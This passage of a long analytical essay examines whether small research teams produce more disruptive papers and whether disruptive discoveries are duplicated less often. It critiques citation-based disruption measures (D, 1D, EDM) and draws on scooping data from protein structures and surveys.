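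A small team can change direction more easily than a large one when something unexpected turns up, because a large team has to coordinate schedules and divided tasks. Walsh notes that nobody knows whether small teams begin with more disruptive ideas or come across them along the way. Citation data can't settle this, because they record only the finished paper. Comparing research proposals with the papers that followed would be a better test.

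Alternatively, the problem may determine the size of the team. Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute suggested to The Conversation that small and large teams work at different stages in the life of an idea. A few people propose it, and if it survives early scrutiny, it attracts money and more researchers. The detection of gravitational waves fits this pattern, because more than 1,000 authors reported it and they were testing a century-old prediction by Einstein. If this explanation is right, splitting that team into small groups would not have produced many disruptive papers.

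The same-author comparison suggests that about a third of the slope comes from different scientists working in teams of different sizes. It can't separate the effects of risk, consensus and coordination from a scientist's tendency to choose different problems when working alone. It also can't show whether the number of people matters more than how they work together. *Small teams disrupt?* (2026), a blog post, describes a preprint by Bili Zheng and Jianhua Hou that analyses more than 14 million papers and argues that team size is mostly a proxy for the structure of the collaboration.

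Funding may favour safe projects too. Wu and colleagues suggest that large teams need a steady run of successes to keep their grants. They compared 2.7 million papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged support from major public agencies with 2.2 million unfunded papers from the same journals and years. Funded small teams were substantially less disruptive than unfunded authors. Wu and colleagues describe these small teams as indistinguishable from funded large teams in the main text, but as even less disruptive than funded large teams in the supplement.

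Reviewers may prefer conservative proposals, or applicants may write conservative ones because they expect that preference. A small team may also feel bound to the plan it promised. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but in all three, small size isn't enough to make funded work disruptive. A funder who followed Evans's advice to back many small efforts but chose them through ordinary grant review might get more small teams doing developmental work.

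## The dispute over whether the small-team effect is real

Wu and colleagues compared small and large teams within the same field, period and author, but did not control for the length of reference lists. Critics argue that this omission explains the small-team effect. In October 2026 Huang and Xie went further and claimed that large teams are more disruptive. Later that month Lin and colleagues, including Lingfei Wu, replied that the critics' new measure misclassifies developmental papers as disruptive.

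### How a longer reference list lowers the score

As the textbook example showed, citing one more work can change the focal paper's score in two ways. Later papers that cite both the focal paper and the added work can move from NF to NB, and papers that cite the added work but not the focal paper can start counting toward NR.

When a reference is added, NF can only fall, while NB and NR can only rise. Moving papers from NF to NB always lowers the score. A larger NR moves the score towards zero, so it raises a negative score.

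Huang and Xie found the expected pattern in 47 million papers from the open database OpenAlex, published before 2020 and with at least five references and one citation. Average D falls steeply as reference lists get longer, turns negative at about 11 references, reaches its lowest point at about 30 and then stays close to zero. The curves look much the same for teams of different sizes.

Huang and Xie also shuffled citations at random while keeping almost every paper's number of references and citations the same. Shuffling destroys any real information about displacement, yet D still fell as reference lists got longer, by about 85 per cent as much as in the real network. But hardly any papers in the shuffled networks count towards NB, so D falls towards zero from above and never turns negative. The result therefore doesn't mean that 85 per cent of the real fall is an artefact. As Huang and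 Xie acknowledge, the test shows only that a large fall can happen without any difference in disruption.

The length of reference lists can explain the team-size effect only if larger teams also cite more. After adjusting for the decade, they cite on average between a third and half of a reference more per extra author. But the averages within each decade are less regular, as this selection from Huang and Xie's supplement shows.

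| Decade | 1 author | 2 authors | 4 authors | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 20.6 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| 1990s | 28.0 | 26.2 | 24.0 | 27.9 |
| 2010s | 35.8 | 35.4 | 34.7 | 43.1 |

In the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, solo papers had longer reference lists on average than papers by teams of any size. Wu and colleagues found that disruption starts falling with the second author, and average list length can't explain that initial drop, but the spread of lengths might. Many solo papers have very short lists, and some have very long ones. Because D falls fastest over the first few references, the short lists would raise the average D of solo papers by more than the long ones lower it.

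### Short and long citation windows

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023) argued in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* that citation inflation also undermines attempts to relate D to anything else that has grown over time, including team size.

In their follow-up, published in 2025, Petersen and colleagues looked for papers that differed in little but the length of their reference lists. From 2011, *PNAS* offered a longer, online-only format called PNAS Plus. Papers in this format averaged 57 references, compared with 41 for ordinary papers, but had similar citation counts and team sizes. Their disruption scores were closer to zero, and in a regression, their longer reference lists accounted for the whole difference. The coefficients imply that doubling the number of references moves a score towards zero by about 0.4 of a standard deviation.

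That comparison used the size of D and ignored its sign, so it shows that longer lists squeeze scores together, but not that they make papers look developmental. Researchers also chose the format of their own papers, so the two groups may have differed in content.

Petersen and colleagues then analysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, adjusting for the number of references and citations. Disruption rose weakly with team size from three authors upwards. The difference between teams of two and teams of 25 was 0.09 of a standard deviation, which they describe as at the level of noise.

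The critics had counted only the first five years of citations. In a 2025 response, Lin and colleagues ran the same model on papers from six years, counting all citations up to 2020. They reproduced the positive effect of team size on disruption for papers from 2015. The relationship began to turn negative for papers from 2010, which had ten years of citations, and was clearly negative for papers from 2000 and 1995. Because papers from different years might differ in other ways, Lin and colleagues also scored 676,831 papers from 2005 twice, once with a five-year window and once with a twenty-year one. The relationship again changed from positive to negative with the longer window.

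These regressions hold the length of the reference list constant, so they answer the critics' objection directly. They also help explain why Wu and colleagues' preprint found a negative effect even over five years. The preprint did not adjust for references, and Huang and Xie also find a negative relationship at two and five years when they make no adjustments. The positive result seems to require both the short window and the adjustments.

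### Running every version of the analysis

The two groups used different data, citation windows and controls, which made it hard to tell what caused the disagreement. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, therefore ran 320 statistical models to cover every combination of the disputed choices. They used 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005 for which Web of Science had a record of every reference.

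The two original models each gave their original answer when applied to the same papers. Of all 320 models, 222 gave a statistically significant negative effect of team size and 38 gave a significant positive one. The results depended most on which variant of the index was used, whether the model adjusted for citations, and whether it compared each author's papers with that author's other papers.

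Adjusting for the number of references changed the estimate by only 0.0013 of a standard deviation per author, compared with 0.0049 for citations. This is evidence against the length of the reference list as the main explanation, but the sample left out papers with fewer than ten references, where D is most sensitive to list length.

Leibel and Bornmann then discarded models they thought hard to defend, such as those with a five-year window or no same-author comparison. Of the 60 that remained, 58 gave a significant negative effect and none a significant positive one. The average estimate was a drop of 0.0091 standard deviations for each extra author. At that rate, a team of seven would score about 0.05 standard deviations below a team of two, or roughly 0.0006 on the scale from −1 to +1. By comparison, the gap between the median author and one at the 90th percentile was 0.3 standard deviations.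 Even among the 60 models, the effect ranged from practically nothing for D with a ten-year window to 0.0154 per author for the DI5 variant with all citations up to 2023.

All 60 models adjust for citations, which is more questionable than Leibel and Bornmann suggest. Citations come after publication and may depend on both team size and how disruptive the paper is. If they do, adjusting for them can distort the relationship between team size and disruptiveness. The sample is also about four fifths biology and medicine, and only 1 per cent engineering.

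They left open whether to adjust for the number of references. Jorge Hirsch's 2005 paper on the h-index, a widely used measure of a researcher's output and citations, has only six references, perhaps because there was little earlier work to cite. If small teams generally cite less because their ideas have fewer predecessors, short reference lists are part of why their work is disruptive, and adjusting for length would remove a real effect. But the adjustment is needed if small teams cite less because they have fewer co-authors who want their own papers on the list. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and the number of references alone can't separate them.

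### Deleting references

Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until each team size had nearly the same mix of reference-list lengths as solo-authored papers. Average D fell with team size before the deletion but rose with it afterwards, at every citation window from two years to no limit. The main test used papers published before 1990, so that all of them had at least thirty years to collect citations. Tests that included later papers gave similar results.

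The reversal is striking, but random deletion probably favours large teams. An author who cites ten works has chosen those ten, whereas randomly cutting a list of forty references to ten may remove the work that mattered most.

A paper might have forty references but build on only one of them. If ten later papers cite both the paper and that key reference, and nobody cites the other thirty-nine, D is −1. If thirty references are then deleted at random, the key one is lost three times out of four, and D becomes +1 when it is. The average after deletion is +0.5. A solo author's paper that had only ten references, including the same key one, and lost none of them would still score −1. Real cases are less extreme, but larger teams lose more references, so any such error tends to raise their scores more.

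Huang and Xie acknowledge that the deletion changes which predecessors remain as well as how many, and they call it a diagnostic rather than a causal test. Comparing papers that already have equally long reference lists would avoid this problem. The 2025 regressions come closer to that comparison, and with long windows they gave the opposite sign. But they also adjusted for citations, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

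### Scoring one reference at a time

Huang and Xie's second approach replaces D altogether. Their one-reference disruption index, or 1D, treats each reference *r* as if it were the only one on the list and calculates

1D(*r*) = (NF − NB) / (NF + NB + NR)

Here NF is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper but not *r*, NB is the number that cite both, and NR is the number that cite *r* but not the focal paper. The focal paper's 1D score is the average over all its references. The score was estimated from thirty random draws per paper to save computing time.

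Adding a reference no longer enlarges a single shared pool of papers, so a longer reference list doesn't automatically lower the score. A famous textbook can't dominate the score either, because it counts as one reference among many.

Average 1D rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It rises in all four broad areas of science, and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. The standard deviation between papers is about 0.15, so the difference is about 0.4 of a standard deviation, far larger than anything in the earlier exchange. (A caption in the supplement gives the rise as 0.019 rather than 0.06, which would be much less impressive.)

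To check that 1D measures something real, Huang and Xie tested whether it distinguishes recognised papers from ordinary ones. They assembled six lists of papers that had won prizes or other recognition, and compared them with 41 million ordinary papers. They used the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen recognised paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 1 means that every recognised paper scores higher than every ordinary one, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that recognised papers tend to score lower.

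| Recognised papers | Number | AUC for D | AUC for 1D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

1D is clearly better at finding celebrated papers in this comparison. But the comparison tests how well a score measures disruption only if celebrated papers are disruptive, and many aren't. In the typology of papers connected with *Science*'s Breakthrough of the Year, only 11 per cent challenged earlier literature. D's AUC of 0.26 on that list may simply mean that most of those breakthroughs were developmental.

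Huang and Xie also point out that Nobel-winning papers average 6.45 authors, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same area and decade. This shows that large teams do important work, which nobody in the dispute denies. The average is also easy to inflate, since a single paper with 1,000 authors would raise the average of a 500-paper set by about two.

### Why 1D can call a developmental paper disruptive

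Lin and colleagues support their criticism of 1D with case studies of Nobel-winning work, mathematical analysis and large-scale publication data. They also argue that 1D brings back the sensitivity to list length that it was meant to remove.

A small example shows how both problems can arise. Suppose eight later papers cite a focal paper, and six of them also cite its one famous reference. Two more papers cite the famous reference but not the focal paper. The focal paper's two other references are obscure, and no later paper cites them.

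| Compared with | NF | NB | NR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All references together (D) | 2 | 6 | 2 | −0.40 |
| Famous reference | 2 | 6 | 2 | −0.40 |
| First obscure reference | 8 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Second obscure reference | 8 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Average of the three references (1D) | | | | +0.53 |

Three quarters of the papers that cite the focal paper also cite its main source, which is what "developmental" means. But 1D counts two works that nobody was citing anyway as fully displaced. If the focal paper had nine such obscure references instead of two, 1D would be 0.86, while D would still be −0.40.

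The problem can arise without obscure references. Suppose ten later papers cite a focal paper, and each also cites a different one of its ten references. Because all ten cite a predecessor, D is −1. For any one reference, though, nine of the papers cite only the focal paper and one cites both, so 1D is +0.8. In general, 1D(*r*) is negative only when more than half of the papers citing the focal paper also cite *r*, which must be uncommon for most references on a list of thirty.

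The example also shows that 1D can depend on list length in the opposite direction from D. Huang and Xie report that 1D increases with the number of references over much of the range, and suggest that longer lists may contain different kinds of work. But if larger teams cite more, and longer lists go with higher 1D, the new result is open to the same objection as the old one. It would be more convincing if 1D also rose with team size among papers with equally long lists.

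Small teams tend to cite less popular work, which raises 1D. That should have helped them, but larger teams still scored higher, which makes the result more convincing.

Citation counts may affect the score more than the length of the reference list does. If few later papers cite both the focal paper and a given reference, 1D(*r*) is close to the focal paper's share of the two works' combined citations. If the focal paper and its only reference each have 100 citations, and ten of the papers citing the focal paper also cite the reference, the score is 80/190, or 0.42. If the focal paper had 400 citations and one in ten of its citing papers still cited the reference, the score would rise to 320/460, or 0.70, only because the focal paper was cited more.

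Extra citations also raise D when its numerator is positive, but they can push a negative D further down. They nearly always raise 1D. Prize-winning papers have far more citations than ordinary ones, so they would score well on 1D whether or not they displaced anything. Large teams also receive more citations on average, which could account for at least part of the rise from 0.19 to 0.25.

Huang and Xie tested whether the number of references could identify recognised papers, and it couldn't, with AUCs between 0.31 and 0.65. The number of citations would have been a much stronger baseline.

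A better test would use papers that people have sorted into disruptive and developmental. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* reports a survey in which twenty scholars nominated papers of each kind. D matched every nomination for the most disruptive paper and all but six for the most developmental. Respondents had seen examples chosen by the researchers who championed D, so the test wasn't fully independent. Still, scoring the same papers with 1D would be an easy way to test whether it can distinguish the two kinds.

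Lin and colleagues also maintain that D shows no systematic dependence on the length of the reference list. This is hard to reconcile with the steep fall in D that Huang and Xie found over the first thirty references, whatever its cause. But their argument doesn't depend on this claim, because they also controlled for list length and still found that larger teams were more likely to produce strongly developmental work.

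### Developing more is not the same as disrupting less

Strongly developmental papers are the right place to look for evidence that large teams develop science. But the first premise of the argument about conceptual alignment research is that small teams produce more *disruptive* work, and that premise depends on the most disruptive papers.

Large teams can have a lower average disruption score even if small teams are no more likely to produce a disruptive paper. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 papers are strongly disruptive for both small and large teams, but 30 of every 1,000 small-team papers are strongly developmental, compared with 70 for large teams. The extra developmental papers lower the large teams' average. A negative effect of team size on the average score, such as the one Leibel and Bornmann found, therefore doesn't show that small teams are more likely to produce disruptive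 papers.

The best evidence about the most disruptive papers comes from Wu and colleagues' original study, in which solo authors were 72 per cent more likely than teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 per cent for disruption. That comparison did not adjust for the length of reference lists. The omission could distort the result most among these top papers, because a paper with only a few references gives later authors few chances to cite one of them, and so can easily get a high score. The most useful next step would be to repeat the comparison among papers with equally long reference lists.

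The original study could only score papers with at least one citation. In Huang and Xie's data, 39 per cent of solo papers have no citations, compared with 18 per cent of papers by five authors. If those shares also held for the original study, the solo advantage per paper *written* would be about 28 per cent rather than 72. The smaller figure is more relevant to funders, since they pay for the uncited papers too.

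It is fairly well established that D depends on list length and that any average effect of team size is small. Leibel and Bornmann's estimate implies that average scores differ by less than 4 per cent of a standard deviation between papers with one author and papers with five. Large teams probably write more of the strongly developmental papers. The claim that they are also more disruptive rests on random deletion and on 1D, and neither supports it well. But the weakness of that claim isn't evidence for the first premise, which still hasn't been tested at the top of the distribution with list length held fixed.

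## Are disruptive papers duplicated less often?

The second premise is that other researchers duplicate disruptive work less often than they duplicate other work. It isn't about team size, so it could be true even if small teams are no more disruptive than large ones.

A direct test would compare the share of disruptive papers that have twins with the share of other papers that do. It needs a measure of disruption that gives a paper the same score whether or not a twin exists. It also needs a search for twins of every paper in a defined set, or at least of a random sample from that set. Famous cases can't substitute for either, because historians look much harder for rival claims to a great discovery than to a minor one.

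### How a twin lowers the disruption index

A paper's D score changes if it has a twin. In the earlier example, where D is 0.4, suppose that another team published the same result a few weeks before the focal paper, and that the focal paper cites this twin. Authors who use a result often credit both teams, so suppose also that five of the six papers that cited only the focal paper now cite the twin as well, and that two further papers cite only the twin.

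The twin is now one of the focal paper's references. The five papers therefore move from NF to NB, and the two further papers join NR.

| Paper scored | NF | NB | NR | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal paper, no twin | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Focal paper, citing its twin | 1 | 7 | 4 | −0.5 |
| The twin | 7 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |

The last row assumes that the twin has the same other references as the focal paper and doesn't cite it. It also assumes that the focal paper is the only later work to cite both the twin and those references. The two teams made the same discovery, yet the twin scores 0.5 and the focal paper −0.5. If the twin also cited the focal paper, the twin's score would drop to −0.31, and both papers would look developmental.

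The DI5 variant has the same problem. In the version of the example with a DI5 of 0.56, the cited twin lowers the score to zero. Huang and Xie's one-reference index (1D) is less affected, because the twin is only one reference among many. Measured against the twin alone, the focal paper scores (3 − 5)/10 = −0.2. If it has nine other references and averages 0.6 against them, adding the twin lowers its 1D from 0.6 to 0.52. But 1D also tends to rise with citations, so it isn't a safe replacement.

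This error biases the comparison in favour of the second premise. Suppose 1,000 papers are truly disruptive and 100 of them have twins, the same 10 per cent as among other papers. If half of those 100 get low scores because they cite their twins, 950 papers still have high scores, and only 50 of them, or 5.3 per cent, have twins. Someone comparing that with the 10 per cent among other papers would wrongly conclude that disruptive work is duplicated about half as often.

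Real papers show the distortion too. *Measuring Disruption and Simultaneous Discoveries*, a web page about research by Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, describes how they examined 57 papers that American Physical Society editors had chosen as milestones but that ranked in the bottom 10 per cent for D. After reading about each paper, they attributed 25 of the low scores to citations between twins or between parts of a series by the same team. This may be one reason D did worse than chance at identifying *Physical Review* milestones in Huang and Xie's comparison.

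Deleting the twin from the focal paper's reference list before calculating D would bring the score in the example back to 0.4. This requires knowing which papers have twins, and it doesn't correct for the citations a paper loses when later authors cite only the other team.

### A measure that is less sensitive to twins

Munjung Kim and her co-authors propose a different score, the embedding disruptiveness measure (EDM), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, a 2025 preprint that *Science Advances* published in April 2026. EDM draws on the whole citation network, whereas D uses only a paper's immediate neighbours.

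The method adapts a technique from language research for learning the meaning of words from the words around them. A computer generates many sequences of related papers, each by starting at one paper and following citations at random. Each paper gets two vectors (lists of numbers that define a direction), one for its past and one for its future. Training adjusts a paper's future vector to predict the past vectors of later papers in its sequences, and its past vector to predict the future vectors of earlier ones.

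After training, a paper's future vector *f* points roughly in the average direction of the past vectors of the papers that followed it. In other words, it summarises what those later papers drew on. The score compares this with the paper's own past vector *p*:

EDM = 1 − cos(*f*, *p*)

If later papers draw on the same literature as the focal paper, the two vectors point the same way and the score is near 0. Vectors at right angles give 1, and opposite vectors give 2. The scale depends on the training settings, so Kim and colleagues recommend comparing ranks instead of raw scores.

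Two papers on the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some elementary particles get mass, show the difference between the two measures. François Englert and Robert Brout published the first in 1964, and Peter Higgs published the second a few weeks later. Englert and Brout's paper has a D of 0.15, which puts it in the top 2.8 per cent. Higgs's paper has a D of −0.27, in the bottom 0.1 per cent. Higgs cited Englert and Brout, who had not cited him, so the two papers resemble the focal paper and the twin in the example. Both papers have an EDM of 0.96. That figure is probably a rank rather than a raw score, which would put each paper ahead of 96 per cent of the others.

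D performed worse on the 1974 discovery of the J/ψ meson, a particle that gave physicists strong evidence for a fourth kind of quark. Two groups found the particle independently and cited each other. According to Physics World's *Have you published a disruptive paper?*, D ranked both papers in the bottom 1 per cent, while EDM ranked both in the top 10 per cent.

In *A New Measure of Scientific Disruption Provides an Innovative Way to Identify and Credit Breakthroughs*, Kim told the University of Virginia that the team found the problem by looking at the papers on which the two measures disagreed most. These turned out to be famous simultaneous discoveries. The project page lists eleven of them and attributes them all to independent teams. That is an overstatement, because only five appear there alongside a paper by an independent team from about the same time.

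Walter Kohn, for example, co-wrote both of the listed papers on density functional theory, a method for calculating the properties of materials. The two papers on electron scattering came from the same collaboration. Steven Weinberg's 1967 paper is paired with one Sheldon Glashow published six years earlier. Even the J/ψ entry is wrong, because it pairs one group's paper with that group's report of a second particle instead of with the paper by Samuel Ting's group.

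So EDM works better for the whole class of closely related papers that later authors cite together, and twins are only some of them. The eleven papers are also weak evidence about twins in general, because Kim and colleagues picked them for having a high EDM and a low D, which excluded any duplicated paper with a low EDM.

EDM probably also depends somewhat on whether a paper has a twin. If a paper cites its twin, training pulls its past vector towards the twin's future vector. That vector points in nearly the same direction as the paper's own future vector, because the same later work followed both papers. The paper's past and future vectors therefore move closer together, and its EDM falls. The effect should be small when the twin is one of thirty references and larger when it is one of five. Nobody seems to have measured it, but one could do so by deleting the citations between known twins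 and retraining the vectors.

Some evidence also suggests that EDM identifies important work. Papers with higher EDM scores had greater odds of being Nobel-winning or milestone papers (odds ratios of 1.34 and 1.23, respectively), while D had no statistically significant relationship with either. As with 1D, though, celebrated papers aren't necessarily disruptive.

### Why the known twins don't give a rate

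Kim and colleagues also used the vectors to search for twins. If two papers report the same discovery, later work should follow from both in much the same way, and their future vectors should be close together. The search produced 18,417 pairs of papers whose future vectors were each other's nearest neighbours. (The project page says the pairs come from Web of Science, but the preprint describes a search of physics papers.)

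The researchers then checked 80 highly cited candidates by hand. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* classifies 34 of them as independent twins and 30 as cases in which the same authors split their work across several publications. The project page combines the two groups and reports that 64 of the 80, or 80 per cent, were genuine simultaneous discoveries. Only the 34 are relevant to duplication, because a team splitting its own result across several papers doesn't show whether anyone else would have found it.

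Of the search's 80 best-known hits, 34 (43 per cent) were real twins. This is not a duplication rate, which would be the share of all discoveries that have a twin, because the 80 candidates were on the list only because they already looked like twins. The search may also be much less accurate for obscure papers than for famous ones, so the 43 per cent can't be applied to all 18,417 pairs to estimate that nearly 8,000 are twins. And the search misses any twin that later authors ignored.

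The rate of scooping has been measured in structural biology, where researchers deposit the protein structures they determine in a shared archive. This lets others identify projects that were competing to determine the same structure. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* reports that the chance of being scooped is about 3 per cent, although the biologists surveyed guessed 27 per cent. Measuring this rate separately for disruptive papers and other papers would test the second premise.

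The largest databases of twins can't supply those figures. Michaël Bikard built one with an algorithm that finds pairs of papers that later authors often cite side by side in the same brackets. As Clancy explains, each paper needs at least five citations, and the full text must be available for at least three of the papers that cite the pair. Nobody knows how many papers meet those conditions, so the share that have twins can't be calculated.

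Combining such a database with D would make the problem worse. When a focal paper cites its twin, every later paper that cites the two side by side counts towards NB. The twins the algorithm finds most easily are therefore often those with the most distorted D.

Finding twins by their vocabulary avoids that problem. Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, searched papers published between 2007 and 2011 for new keywords that stayed in use. They used citations and co-authorship to check whether innovative papers that appeared at the same time were independent, and found that 19 out of 22 were. That is a much higher share than Kim and colleagues' 34 out of 80, but the methods differ too much to compare the two results. Two teams can also start using the same new term without making the same discovery.

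### Papers that displace the same reference

*Is Science Inevitable?* argues that breakthroughs are usually multiple discoveries, which would count against the second premise. Li and colleagues use D itself to find the multiples. They take a high score to mean that a paper has displaced its most cited reference, and they count papers that displace the same reference as a multiple discovery.

Li and colleagues applied this to 12,564 papers published between 1900 and 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2. They report 624 multiples from their database, but not what share of the 12,564 papers belonged to one, and their conclusion depends on that share. If 624 is the number of groups, the groups would have to average more than ten papers each for most of the 12,564 to belong to one. With three papers per group, about 15 per cent would belong to a multiple, and the other 85 per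 cent would be singular events, which are supposed to be unusual.

It is also doubtful that papers that displace the same reference made the same discovery. In one of the study's examples, John Nash's 1951 paper on non-cooperative games displaced *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. That book also set out a theory of how a rational person chooses between risky options. A paper showing that real people choose differently might displace the book too. It would then count as a twin of Nash's paper, although neither author could have replaced the other.

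Li and colleagues base their definition partly on the fact that high-scoring papers tend to be in the same field as their most cited reference. But the classification they use has only 292 fields, and one of them is molecular biology, which would include thousands of unrelated discoveries.

The definition also excludes many real twins, because a paper that cites its twin tends to have a low D. For example, Higgs's paper on the Higgs mechanism scores −0.27 and Englert and Brout's scores 0.15. Both are below the cut-off of 0.2, so neither would qualify if the scores were the same in Li and colleagues' data.

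Alan Turing's paper only just qualifies. Its D is 0.22 in this study but 0.71 in the case study described earlier, so the score depends heavily on the choice of data. Turing cited Church's work, so later papers that cite both men lower his score. The study is also inconsistent about which paper Turing displaced. In the text, Turing and Church are twins who both displaced Gödel, but in a figure Turing displaces Church. Under the study's definition, they are twins only if Gödel's paper, not Church's, was the most cited of Turing's references.

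Li and colleagues' other evidence is the distribution of multiples by size. Merton's model is a Poisson distribution, which would result if each discovery had many potential discoverers, each with the same small, independent chance of success. Very large multiples should then be extremely rare. Li and colleagues find more of them than the model predicts, both in their own data and in three collections that don't rely on D: Merton's 264 cases, 1,434 cases that the psychologist Dean Simonton compiled, and 880 from the protein archive.

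Large multiples can arise simply because some problems are more crowded than others. If every problem has an expected 1.6 independent solvers, about 2.4 per cent of problems will have five or more. If half the problems have an expected 0.2 solvers and half have 3, the average is still 1.6, but the share with five or more rises to about 9 per cent. A long tail is therefore good evidence that the amount of duplication varies between problems. It doesn't imply that most discoveries are inevitable, since many of the less crowded problems in this example have no solver.

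The multiples that Li and colleagues define by a shared reference have an even simpler explanation. A few works are cited so often that they are the most cited reference in a vast number of papers. Some of those papers will have a high D, and they will form large groups even if each reports a different discovery.

Even if all 624 multiples were genuine, they would not test the second premise. The analysis included only disruptive papers, so there are no developmental papers to compare them with.

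### Disruptive discoveries with several discoverers

Gerald Guralnik, Carl Hagen and Tom Kibble were the third team to discover the Higgs mechanism independently in 1964, so teams of one, two and three people arrived at it within months of each other. This theoretical work had a lasting effect on particle physics, but physicists would still have had the mechanism that year if any one of the three teams had done something else.

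Reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, is perhaps a better example of disruption in the ordinary sense, because most biologists had thought that genetic information flowed only from DNA to RNA. David Baltimore reported it in 1970, and Howard Temin and Satoshi Mizutani reported it separately the same year. In 1973, David Gross and Frank Wilczek, and separately David Politzer, discovered asymptotic freedom, the weakening of the force between quarks at short distances. The papers on both discoveries rank in the bottom 1 per cent for D and the top 6 per cent for EDM.

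These cases show that a small team's disruptive discovery can be duplicated. Such discoveries may still be duplicated less often than others. The cases can't settle this, because they are on record partly for being famous, and there is no count of equally disruptive discoveries that had only one discoverer. They also don't suggest that small teams' work is duplicated *more* often than large teams' work. Theorists in the 1960s usually worked in small teams, and two large groups each discovered the J/ψ meson.

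Nobody appears to have published a comparison of duplication rates between more and less disruptive papers, or between small and large teams. Kim hopes others will use EDM to study what kinds of teams produce breakthroughs, but such studies would be a new test of the first premise, not the second.

A measure of disruption that doesn't use citations might work better for this purpose. *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index* (Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned survey in which immunologists will name a revolutionary discovery in their field and the paper or papers associated with it. Because a respondent can name several papers, twins could receive equal credit even if one cited the other. The researchers plan to compare the answers with D and DI5 but have no results yet.

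The survey will probably be too small to test the second premise. Bornmann and colleagues have email addresses for 18,139 immunologists and expect about 2.8 per cent to complete it, or roughly 500 people, many of whom may name the same discoveries. If 3 per cent of ordinary papers and 1.5 per cent of disruptive papers have a twin, a study would need about 1,500 papers of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also have to search equally hard for twins in both groups, including twins of forgotten papers.

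## Which ideas attract several independent teams

Nobody has measured whether disruptive papers have fewer twins than other papers, but economists have studied why several teams pursue the same result. The second premise is more plausible if disruptive work by small teams resembles the projects that attract few rivals.

### A model of crowding

Suppose a team makes a discovery while *N* other teams are able to make it too, each with a probability *p* of doing so before hearing the news. The expected number of other finders is *Np*. If the teams succeed or fail independently and *p* is small, the chance that at least one of them produces a twin is

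P(twin) = 1 − exp(−*Np*)

This is the Poisson model that Li and colleagues tested, applied to a single discovery.

| Able teams | Chance of success for each | Expected other finders | Chance of a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 2 | 86% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 40 | 0.25% | 0.1 | 10% |

Forty teams working on a very hard problem are no more likely to produce a twin than two teams working on an easier one. The formula doesn't include disruption or team size, so these can predict duplication only if they correlate with the number of able teams or with each team's chance of success.

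Teams often depend on the same instrument or theorem, which makes twins more likely than the formula implies. Suppose a new instrument has a 50 per cent chance of working, and each of 40 other teams has a 10 per cent chance of making the discovery if it works and no chance if it doesn't. Each team's overall chance is still 5 per cent. Once one team has made the discovery, the instrument must work, so the expected number of other finders is four and the chance of a twin is 98 per cent.

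### How common duplication is

In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, and 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. Clancy assumes that people are on average halfway through a project when they answer such a survey, which puts the risk over a whole project at about 2.5 per cent. At that rate, about 64 per cent of scientists would be scooped at least once over forty projects, close to the 63 per cent in the survey who said it had happened to them.

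The economists Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, got a similar figure from the Protein Data Bank, the shared archive of protein structures. A deposit usually stays confidential for two to six months, until the paper comes out. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two teams deposited the same or a very similar protein before either structure became public. Of 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017, 3,279 were in a race and 1,668 (2.5 per cent of all projects) lost one.

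The rate depends on what one counts, as the table shows. The last two rows come from Clancy's review.

| What was counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Protein projects that lost a late race | 2.5% |
| Protein projects in a late race, won or lost | 4.9% |
| First structures of a protein that were in a late race | 7.7% |
| New keywords in evolutionary medicine that more than one paper introduced in the same year | 5.6% |
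| US patents in a formal dispute over who invented first | 0.02% |

The 7.7 per cent figure is probably the most relevant to the second premise, because it leaves out repeat studies of proteins whose structure was already known. It also leaves out structures from public mapping programmes, whose scientists care less about being first. The keyword figure is probably too high, since one author could have written both papers. The patent figure counts only conflicts that reached a formal decision.

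The protein rates all exclude rivals who gave up before depositing anything. Hill and Stein also dropped races in which the two structures came out less than two weeks apart, and pairs that a journal published together, so some of the closest races are missing. On the other hand, structural biology is unusually secretive. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80 per cent of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulate findings before publication. In a field where people share early drafts, rivals would hear of each other sooner and fewer would finish the same project.

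A protein also has one structure to find, so it is easy to tell when two teams have the same result. Hill and Stein contrast this with economics, where two papers can study how a minimum wage affects employment and use such different methods that neither scoops the other. If a field like economics has a low duplication rate, part of the reason may be that two papers are rarely similar enough to count as twins.

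### Do promising projects attract more rivals?

A fair test of whether important discoveries attract more teams requires a measure of importance that was available before the discoveries were made. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) built such a measure for 20,434 newly determined protein structures.

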